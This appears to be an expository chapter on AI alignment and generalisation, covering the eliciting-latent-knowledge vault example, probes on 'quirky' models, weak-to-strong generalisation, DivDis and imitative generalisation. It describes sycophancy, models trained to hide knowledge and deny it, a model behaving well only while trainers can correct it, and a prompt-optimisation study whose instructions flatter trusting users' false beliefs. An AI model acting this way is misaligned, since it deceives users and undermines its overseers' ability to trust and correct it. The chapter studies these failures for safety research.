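Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make the optimistic case for language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If the feedback comes close enough to what people want, the simplest procedure that fits it may be the intended one. A network with a simplicity bias would then correct the labellers' mistakes rather than learn them. The case is stronger if many people with different blind spots do the labelling. If nothing in the input shows who wrote a label, most of their individual mistakes look like random noise, which no rule can predict.

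Mistakes that most labellers share don't cancel out in this way. Harris and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. If labellers reward agreement, the short rule "agree with the user" removes a lot of training error. A model can learn this rule without simulating a person in any detail, and still answer truthfully whenever the user has expressed no opinion. So the alternative to truthful answering may be much simpler than the human simulator in the vault example.

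When the labels contain no mistakes, we compare the lengths of two additions to the network. One translates the network's information into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would believe. A language model has learned mostly from human writing, so both could be short. A model trained on sensor readings may contain little about people, so predicting their beliefs would take a longer addition, but the model's own terms may also be hard to translate. Nobody knows how to measure either length in a large model.

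### What careful labelling can establish

Three claims about a trained model are easy to confuse:

1. People produced the labels with good intent.
2. The intended procedure fits the labels.
3. The model has learned the intended procedure.

Careful labelling can establish that the labellers meant well and that truthful answers match their labels, but it can't establish anything about what the model has learned. Suppose two companies each train a reporter for the vault. The first tells its staff to label whether the diamond is really there. The second wants a product that keeps customers calm, so it tells its staff to label whether a customer who saw the video would believe the diamond is there. Customers can see everything that happens in the training episodes, so both companies produce the same labels. If they also use the same learner and seed, they get the same reporter, which could be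 a human simulator even though the first company wanted an honest one.

Good intent doesn't even guarantee that the intended procedure fits the labels, because a sincere labeller who has misunderstood something will give wrong ones. Good intent isn't necessary either, since a bored labeller who copies from a correct answer key will give right labels.

Checking the labels again doesn't help either, because both reporters fit all of them. People have to test the model on cases where the truth differs from what the labellers would believe. They can stage some of these cases, for instance by hiding a theft from the labellers. If the reporter then reports the diamond is gone, it isn't simulating those labellers, though it might be simulating the better-informed people who staged the theft.

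### A proposed test of honesty

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano suggests an experiment that people could run without waiting for more capable AI. He imagines a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Its trainers can look up French grammar and word meanings in books, but can't judge whether a French writer sounds angry or sad. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and meaning, then ask about tone. The model must have some information about tone, since it uses tone to predict the next word, but it may not give that information when asked. Bilingual people could test this by playing the trainers. They would answer only the questions about grammar and meaning during training, then judge the model's answers about tone.

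He expected that training on two kinds of question wouldn't be enough to get honest answers about a third. He was more hopeful about also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. Even someone who speaks no French can reject "*en colère* means 'angry'" as a reply to "Is the author angry or sad?" With enough such checks, the model would have to either tell the truth or make things up very convincingly, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. A sceptic replied that many policies between those two extremes would also pass the checks, because their answers would be coherent but often wrong.

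Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He warned that such a result might not carry over to harder cases, because pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few fluent but false ones. He thought a game would make a more convincing test, for example with a model that plays StarCraft but has never read anything about it. A negative result would also be ambiguous. He didn't expect models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to follow the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary cause.

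### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that represent the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In an addition task, when the prompt named Bob, the model accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high, so it called 21 + 33 = 64 true and 21 + 33 = 54 false. Fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of twelve tasks produced 96 quirky models.

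The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity at one layer, to predict Alice's labels using only her examples. They point out that this training set is ambiguous, because the correct answer and the model's answer are the same in Alice's examples and differ only in Bob's.

What a probe had learned to predict depended on the layer. In the middle layers, probes usually still gave the correct answer for Bob when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead. The labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what was easy to read from each layer.

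The researchers measured each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the best method closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it closed 89%.

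One of the methods provides a modest test of whether requiring consistency favours the truth. It uses no labels, and looks for a direction in the network's activity that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. These probes rarely followed the model's output, which suggests that requiring consistency does favour the truth. However, they were less accurate overall, closing 54% of the gap. Training them on all the examples, including Bob's, reduced that figure to 15%.

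These results support one of the optimists' claims, that a network can keep a readable representation of the truth while it outputs something else. But the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice, which favoured keeping that representation. A model whose labellers never corrected a certain mistake might not represent the truth about it. The researchers also had a true answer for every test question, and they proposed their rule for choosing a layer after seeing that middle layers generalised better.

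Later studies used models that hid information more deliberately. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user and denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods on a range of models that state things they represent as false. Prompts that encourage honesty and general fine-tuning against deception worked best. In both studies, the researchers could tell when a method had succeeded because they already knew what the models were hiding. This check isn't available in the vault example if the theft is undetectable.

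### Students that outperform their supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried another way to study labels from a supervisor who knows less than the model. They fine-tuned a small "weak" model on a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger "strong" model on those labels, including the wrong ones. When the strong model did better than its supervisor, they called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

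The measure, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 25%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

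The student moves towards the truth even though copying the supervisor would fit the labels better, which seems to favour the view that a model can inherit the intent behind its labels. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the usual explanation is that the strong model already represents the task well and the labels only have to bring this out. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this idea by first training the student, without labels, on text related to the task. Harris and colleagues report that this reliably improved the student's accuracy afterwards, as one would expect if it made the right concept easier to learn.

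*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at what a student model and its supervisor each contribute. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and reach 75% if the two are right about different things. Such gains come from information the student already had, so they needn't involve the supervisor's intent.

Other explanations concern how the student learns. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* summarises them, the student may have more capacity, stronger regularisation or a training run short enough to end before it has absorbed all the mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theory in which the gain occurs when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. In each explanation, the student avoids a mistake because of its inductive bias.

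*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses a small example to show how little the truth affects which parts of its labels a student learns. Let u, z and v be three independent coin tosses, each worth −1 or 1. One supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z and drops v. Whether dropping v helps depends on the true function, which influences the student only through the labels.

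| True function | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Both rows have the same labels and the same student, but the student has filtered out something true in the first and a mistake in the second. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't enough to distinguish the two situations, although a limited number of correct labels is.

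### Which mistakes students reproduce

Recent papers report that students inherit part of their supervisor's error. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that strong models overfit wrong labels on mathematics questions. Removing the wrong labels isn't enough, because the remaining questions may teach the student too little about hard problems. Some models reached a PGR of 100% with both better labels and better questions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training a student for too long on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for one theoretical model, that training on weak labels or an improved version of them gives a biased estimate of the target.

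The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely partly on backgrounds, as when most cows in the training pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their theory, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both models' data. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink and can disappear, even with unlimited labels. Giving the student more cows in deserts can therefore backfire, because the supervisor still labels them. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results across ten pairs of models.

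Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. Another AI model rated 82.0% of the Llama model's paired answers to politically opposed requests as even-handed before this training, and 49.8% afterwards. The figure was 64.8% when each training prompt also described the slant of the person judging the article and the test prompt described an unbiased judge. Describing the judge recovered part of the loss by adding information to the inputs, so the model no longer had to infer the intent from the labels alone.

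In a second experiment, they rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with users about simple sums, and again described the judge in the prompt. When the test prompt described a strict judge, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it went on agreeing with the user, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

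Weak-to-strong experiments that use small models as supervisors may also underestimate how easily a student model learns the mistakes of human supervisors. Pretraining text contains a great deal about what people believe and how they go wrong, but very little about the mistakes of a particular small network. GPT-2's mistakes may therefore be harder for the student to imitate than those of a person who trusts every statement with a citation.

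## Making extrapolation depend less on the learner

Engineers can try to improve a model's inductive bias by changing the pretraining text or by penalizing reporters that simulate a person. They can also make the model's behaviour depend less on that bias. One way is to have people label inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, so that the labels no longer fit every rule. Another is to ask people how the old labels should carry over to new kinds of input, so that the network only has to copy their answers.

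### A cow in the desert

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell a rule based on the animal from one based on the background, but somebody has to notice that such a picture matters. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) automated the search for it with a method called DivDis, which uses the labelled pictures and a collection of unlabelled ones that includes some of the missing combinations.

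The network has a shared body and two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σ E(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

E(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R penalises a head for giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same answer, and the λs set how much each term counts.

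If the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows and camels on grass and on sand, two heads that classify by the background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If one head classifies by the animal instead, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement would be less reliable, because a head could reverse the background head's answers on the unlabelled pictures and still depend only on the background. DivDis penalises this because the mutual information would again be one bit.

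After training, the method ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ. A person labels the top few, and the engineers keep the head that gets most of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds. In the training set, every water bird was on water and every land bird was on land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately in the usual way scored 34.8% together. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis scored 82.4%. In tests of this kind, it did better with four labels from the new pictures than two other methods did with 128.

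On the joined digits and vehicles, where ordinary training does no better than guessing, DivDis scored over 75%, and one label was enough to find the better head. The researchers could also choose a head without a new label. They plotted which part of a training picture influenced each head and found that one used the digit and the other the vehicle, so anyone who knows that the vehicle is what matters can pick the right head.

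*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why the usual approach to *active learning*, requesting labels wherever a single model is unsure, fails. In a small example with two features, a model that had learned a misleading correlation was highly confident about many inputs it got wrong, so the method never chose them for labelling. It chose inputs the model was unsure about but already got right. The paper's alternative is to average the uncertainty over all pictures from each source, such as a camera or a country, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, but it requires records of where the pictures came from.

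### 6,188 alternatives to the snow rule

The learner's bias still affects which alternative DivDis finds. In the example with four breeds and six backgrounds, the training set covers four of the 24 combinations. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain all 24 combinations equally often and one head has learned the snow rule. The other head must fit the training labels, be statistically independent of the snow rule, and output "labrador" for a quarter of the unlabelled pictures.

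The breed rule meets these conditions, but so do 6,187 other labellings. All of them assign "labrador" to the labrador in snow and to exactly five of the 17 untrained combinations outside the snow. Under the breed rule, those five are the ones that contain labradors. The conditions don't favour that set of five over any other, so whether the network learns the breed rule depends on its own bias.

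D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains one model in the usual way and then a second that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first as much as possible on unlabelled pictures. If those pictures show only the eight combinations on which the breed rule and the snow rule differ, the second model has to give the breed rule's answers. If they also show the 12 combinations on which the two rules agree, D-BAT pushes the second model towards wrong answers, such as calling a bulldog on a beach a labrador.

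*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports this pattern for the joined digits and vehicles. D-BAT worked best when the digit and vehicle rules disagreed on every unlabelled picture, and DivDis worked best when they disagreed on half. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. In tests on birds and office objects, using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. The researchers could also choose unlabelled pictures that made one type of network succeed while another did no better than chance, or the reverse. Searching for more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement.

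*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, ACE, which looks for rules that disagree on only some inputs. This seems closer to how real rules differ, since the breed and snow rules agree on most of the combinations missing from the training set.

### Broader training for language models

Unlike breeds and backgrounds, the situations a language model will meet cannot be listed. A 2026 proposal, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, recommends training on a wider range of decisions in a wider range of contexts.

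The proposal's analogy is a network trained to recognise forks. If the training set has forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between familiar examples. A six-tined fork lies outside them, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is even further away. Training a model as a chatbot and then relying on its judgement about running the world would be like testing the fork network on the wooden fork.

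Developers could generate many variations of scenarios that involve a few critical decisions. In one scenario, a user argues that the model must help copy its own weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could influence the people around it so that the world runs in a way nearly everyone would prefer. These scenarios would make up a small part of training, so they might not add much to its cost.

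Each scenario can rule out only the procedures that give the wrong answer in it. If the generated scenarios all have a recognisable style, a model could learn to behave well only in scenarios of that style, much as the snow rule works only where labradors stand in snow. Varying the scenarios' length, details and setting makes this less likely.

The proposal also describes a different failure. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, a few examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant will conflict with the rest, and a model that reasons well might later decide that those examples were mistaken. According to the proposal, little experimental work has tested this approach on alignment directly. A related study, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment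 and similar failures. It found a consistent trade-off, so this protection may have drawbacks.

### When nobody knows the right label

DivDis can find the cow in the desert because the person labelling the image can recognise a cow. The vault example is harder because a theft may leave no trace on the video. A person who labels such an episode from the video will write "safe", and DivDis would then keep the human simulator and discard the direct translator.

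The disagreement could still be a useful warning, since people can investigate before they trust either reporter. Sometimes they can also wait for the answer, as when two models disagree about whether a merger is coming. But if no test or later event would reveal the theft, nobody can supply a label that separates the truth from what people would believe.

### Letting people extrapolate

In a 2020 post, "Better priors as a safety problem", Christiano argued that fitting a neural network to data uses the wrong prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 critical review, explains the two dangers he had in mind. A model may follow the instrumental policy, or it may acquire some other goal and predict well only while its trainers can correct it. Christiano attributed both dangers to the kind of simple solution that networks favour.

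His proposed remedy, "learning the prior", has people extrapolate from the old data to the new. If both datasets are small, an expert can study the labelled data and label all the new inputs herself. If there are too many new inputs for that, she labels a random sample of them, and a network trained on her labels labels the rest. The network then only interpolates, because its training inputs come from the same source as the inputs it will label. For example, if 2% of a million new photographs show labradors on a beach, a random sample of 5,000 gives the network about 100 of them to train on.

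The argument from identical labels still applies, but the expert is now part of the learner. If the snow program had labelled D, she would still assume that "labrador" meant the breed, and her labels for the beach would be wrong.

A harder case is when D is too large for anyone to read. Christiano's idea was to look for a text Z that contains the lessons of D, such as background facts, rules of thumb and estimates. The best text maximises

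log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the labelled examples (x, y) in D. Prior(Z) is the probability people give to Z before they see the data. The function f(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to label y for input x if they assume that Z is true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with both terms taken from human judgement. Nobody has to read all of D, because each judgement concerns either Z or a single example.

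### Huskies on grass

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds' names. Every husky in D is on snow, but some huskies in D\* are on grass. Z is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed.

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a network learns to predict their judgements. In practice, they would compare two sets of instructions at a time, because comparing is easier than naming a probability.
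2. People look at a photograph together with some instructions and judge how likely each label is. Another network learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search uses the two networks to find the instructions with the highest total score. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of D\*. A network learns from these labels and labels the rest.

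Suppose D has 1,000 photographs, and the only dogs on snow are the 50 huskies. Someone proposes three instructions: a husky looks like a wolf, a husky is whatever appears in a picture with a white bottom half, or a husky is a hairless dog. Labellers who have never heard of huskies might give the first and third instructions a prior of one in 1,000 each, and give the second a prior of one in 10 million. They give every correct label a probability of 95% under either of the first two instructions, but under the third they give "husky" a probability of only 1% for each real husky.

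| Instruction | log Prior(Z) | Fit to the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −51.3 | −58.2 |
| White bottom half | −16.1 | −51.3 | −67.4 |
| Hairless | −6.9 | −279.0 | −285.9 |

The labels count heavily against the hairless-dog instruction but fit the other two equally well. The prior puts the wolf-like-dog instruction ahead by 9.2, or odds of 10,000 to 1. As with a network, more photographs of huskies on snow wouldn't change those odds. But here the odds come from people, who find it implausible that a dog's breed should depend on the ground it stands on. In step 4, a labeller with the winning instruction sees a wolf-like dog on grass and writes "husky".

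In Barnes's scheme, a text scores well only if people who use it can predict the labels. It would be simpler to train a network on D and also reward it for giving explanations that sound sensible, but those explanations would not have to match what the network does.

### What the network still decides

A reader of Christiano's post asked whether the scheme only moves the problem, since another network, with its own bias, now predicts what people would say. Christiano replied that one can draw unlimited samples from D\*, and that networks do well on inputs like those they trained on. Another reader pointed out that two architectures trained on the same human answers would still disagree on some inputs. So people's beliefs determine most of the extrapolation from snow to grass, but the network's bias still affects predictions about individual photographs, especially unusual ones.

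Random samples can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and its chance of giving a catastrophic answer to any one question is 1/(10N). The chance that no such failure appears among the first N questions is about 90%, and the chance of at least one among the next 10N is about 63%. Christiano agreed that sampling only limits average error, and that rare failures need another remedy, such as deliberately searching for inputs that cause them. But he argued that without the human answers, nobody could tell whether an answer was good or bad, so there would be nothing to search for.

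The danger is greater if the failures aren't random. *Notes on Learning the Prior* mentions a model that keeps track of the date, or can tell when its trainers can no longer change it. The sampled questions and the later ones may have the same content, but people ask them at different times. A model that behaves well only during training would fit all the human answers, so the scheme doesn't remove Christiano's second danger.

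### A text too large to judge

People are also poor at assigning prior probabilities, even to fairly simple statements, which is one reason they need experiments. One possible reply is that they could consult AI assistants and adopt the network's prior if they came to trust it more than their own. In principle, the scheme would then be no worse by their own standards than ordinary training, but this assumes they can tell which prior is better.

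Finding the best Z may also be far harder than fitting a network to D. Ordinary training follows a gradient, but a search over long texts has no direct equivalent. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate them, which would narrow the search. Christiano thought the search had to be nearly as easy as ordinary training for the scheme to compete. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could achieve this if it was possible at all.

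The size of Z is a more basic difficulty. A few pages may be enough for dog breeds, but a text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long, and it is unclear how to put knowledge of protein folding into words. AI assistants could find the relevant passages when people label a single photograph, but people have to assess the whole text to judge Prior(Z).

*Notes on Learning the Prior* examines why it is hard to do this in pieces. If Z makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. A single claim that is certainly false makes that chance zero, however useful the rest are. Most claims in a real text depend on one another, and people can keep only a few in mind at once.

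People who judge only a few claims at a time can miss a contradiction. Take three claims about the roll of a four-sided die: it shows 1 or 2, it shows 1 or 3, and it shows 1 or 4. Any two are true together with probability ¼, and so are all three. If the third claim becomes "it shows 2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability ¼, but the three can't all be true. Someone who considered only pairs would give the same answers in both cases. Larger examples of this kind mislead people who consider three or four claims at a time. An AI that wanted to defend a bad Z could cite the pairs as evidence.

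Barnes also discusses a Z that is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain unit responds to dogs' ears. Even a blind labeller could then classify photographs by running the network and reading which parts were active. A note that wrongly described the snow detector as a husky detector could still fit every label in D. But people who saw that this unit responded without any sign of ears, tail or fluffy coat would find the note implausible, and the prior would count against it.

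This form of Z needs much less text, but people have to understand a network well enough to judge the notes. About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the network people would otherwise have trained. The scheme then looks much like *Microscope AI*, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without running the network to make decisions. The hard part of both is finding a description of the network's knowledge that people can understand.

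### Experiments so far

Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and later said in a podcast that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. In June 2026, a commenter who thought the idea was promising knew of no experiments on it.

The comment responded to the closest experiment so far, which Biddulph and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They searched for written instructions that would earn a language model a high reward, without changing the model's weights. A second model repeatedly revised the instructions based on the results. The researchers had deliberately put a flaw in each of three reward schemes. One scheme rewarded the model for endorsing users' strange beliefs, but only if the users had a history of trusting its advice.

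For that scheme, the search produced instructions to check the user's history, then confirm the suspicions of trusting users and correct those of sceptical ones. A person can read these instructions and object to them, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning stores the same strategy in its weights. Across the three tasks, most of the instructions that led to frequent cheating described the cheating openly. Models that cheated as often after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

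When the researchers had another model delete the objectionable parts, cheating fell. In a few cases some cheating remained, because the deletion had missed harmless-looking phrases that caused it. So someone who can read a text may still be unable to predict what a model will do with it. In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any of the instructions did, which supports the worry about cost and competitiveness.

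In Barnes's terms, the instructions are a Z, but a language model rather than a person applies them, and the search's score doesn't include how plausible people find them. People can reject a bad Z only after the search has finished. A first test of whether the human prior changes how a model extrapolates would be to add people's plausibility judgements to the score, then test the result on cases like huskies on grass.
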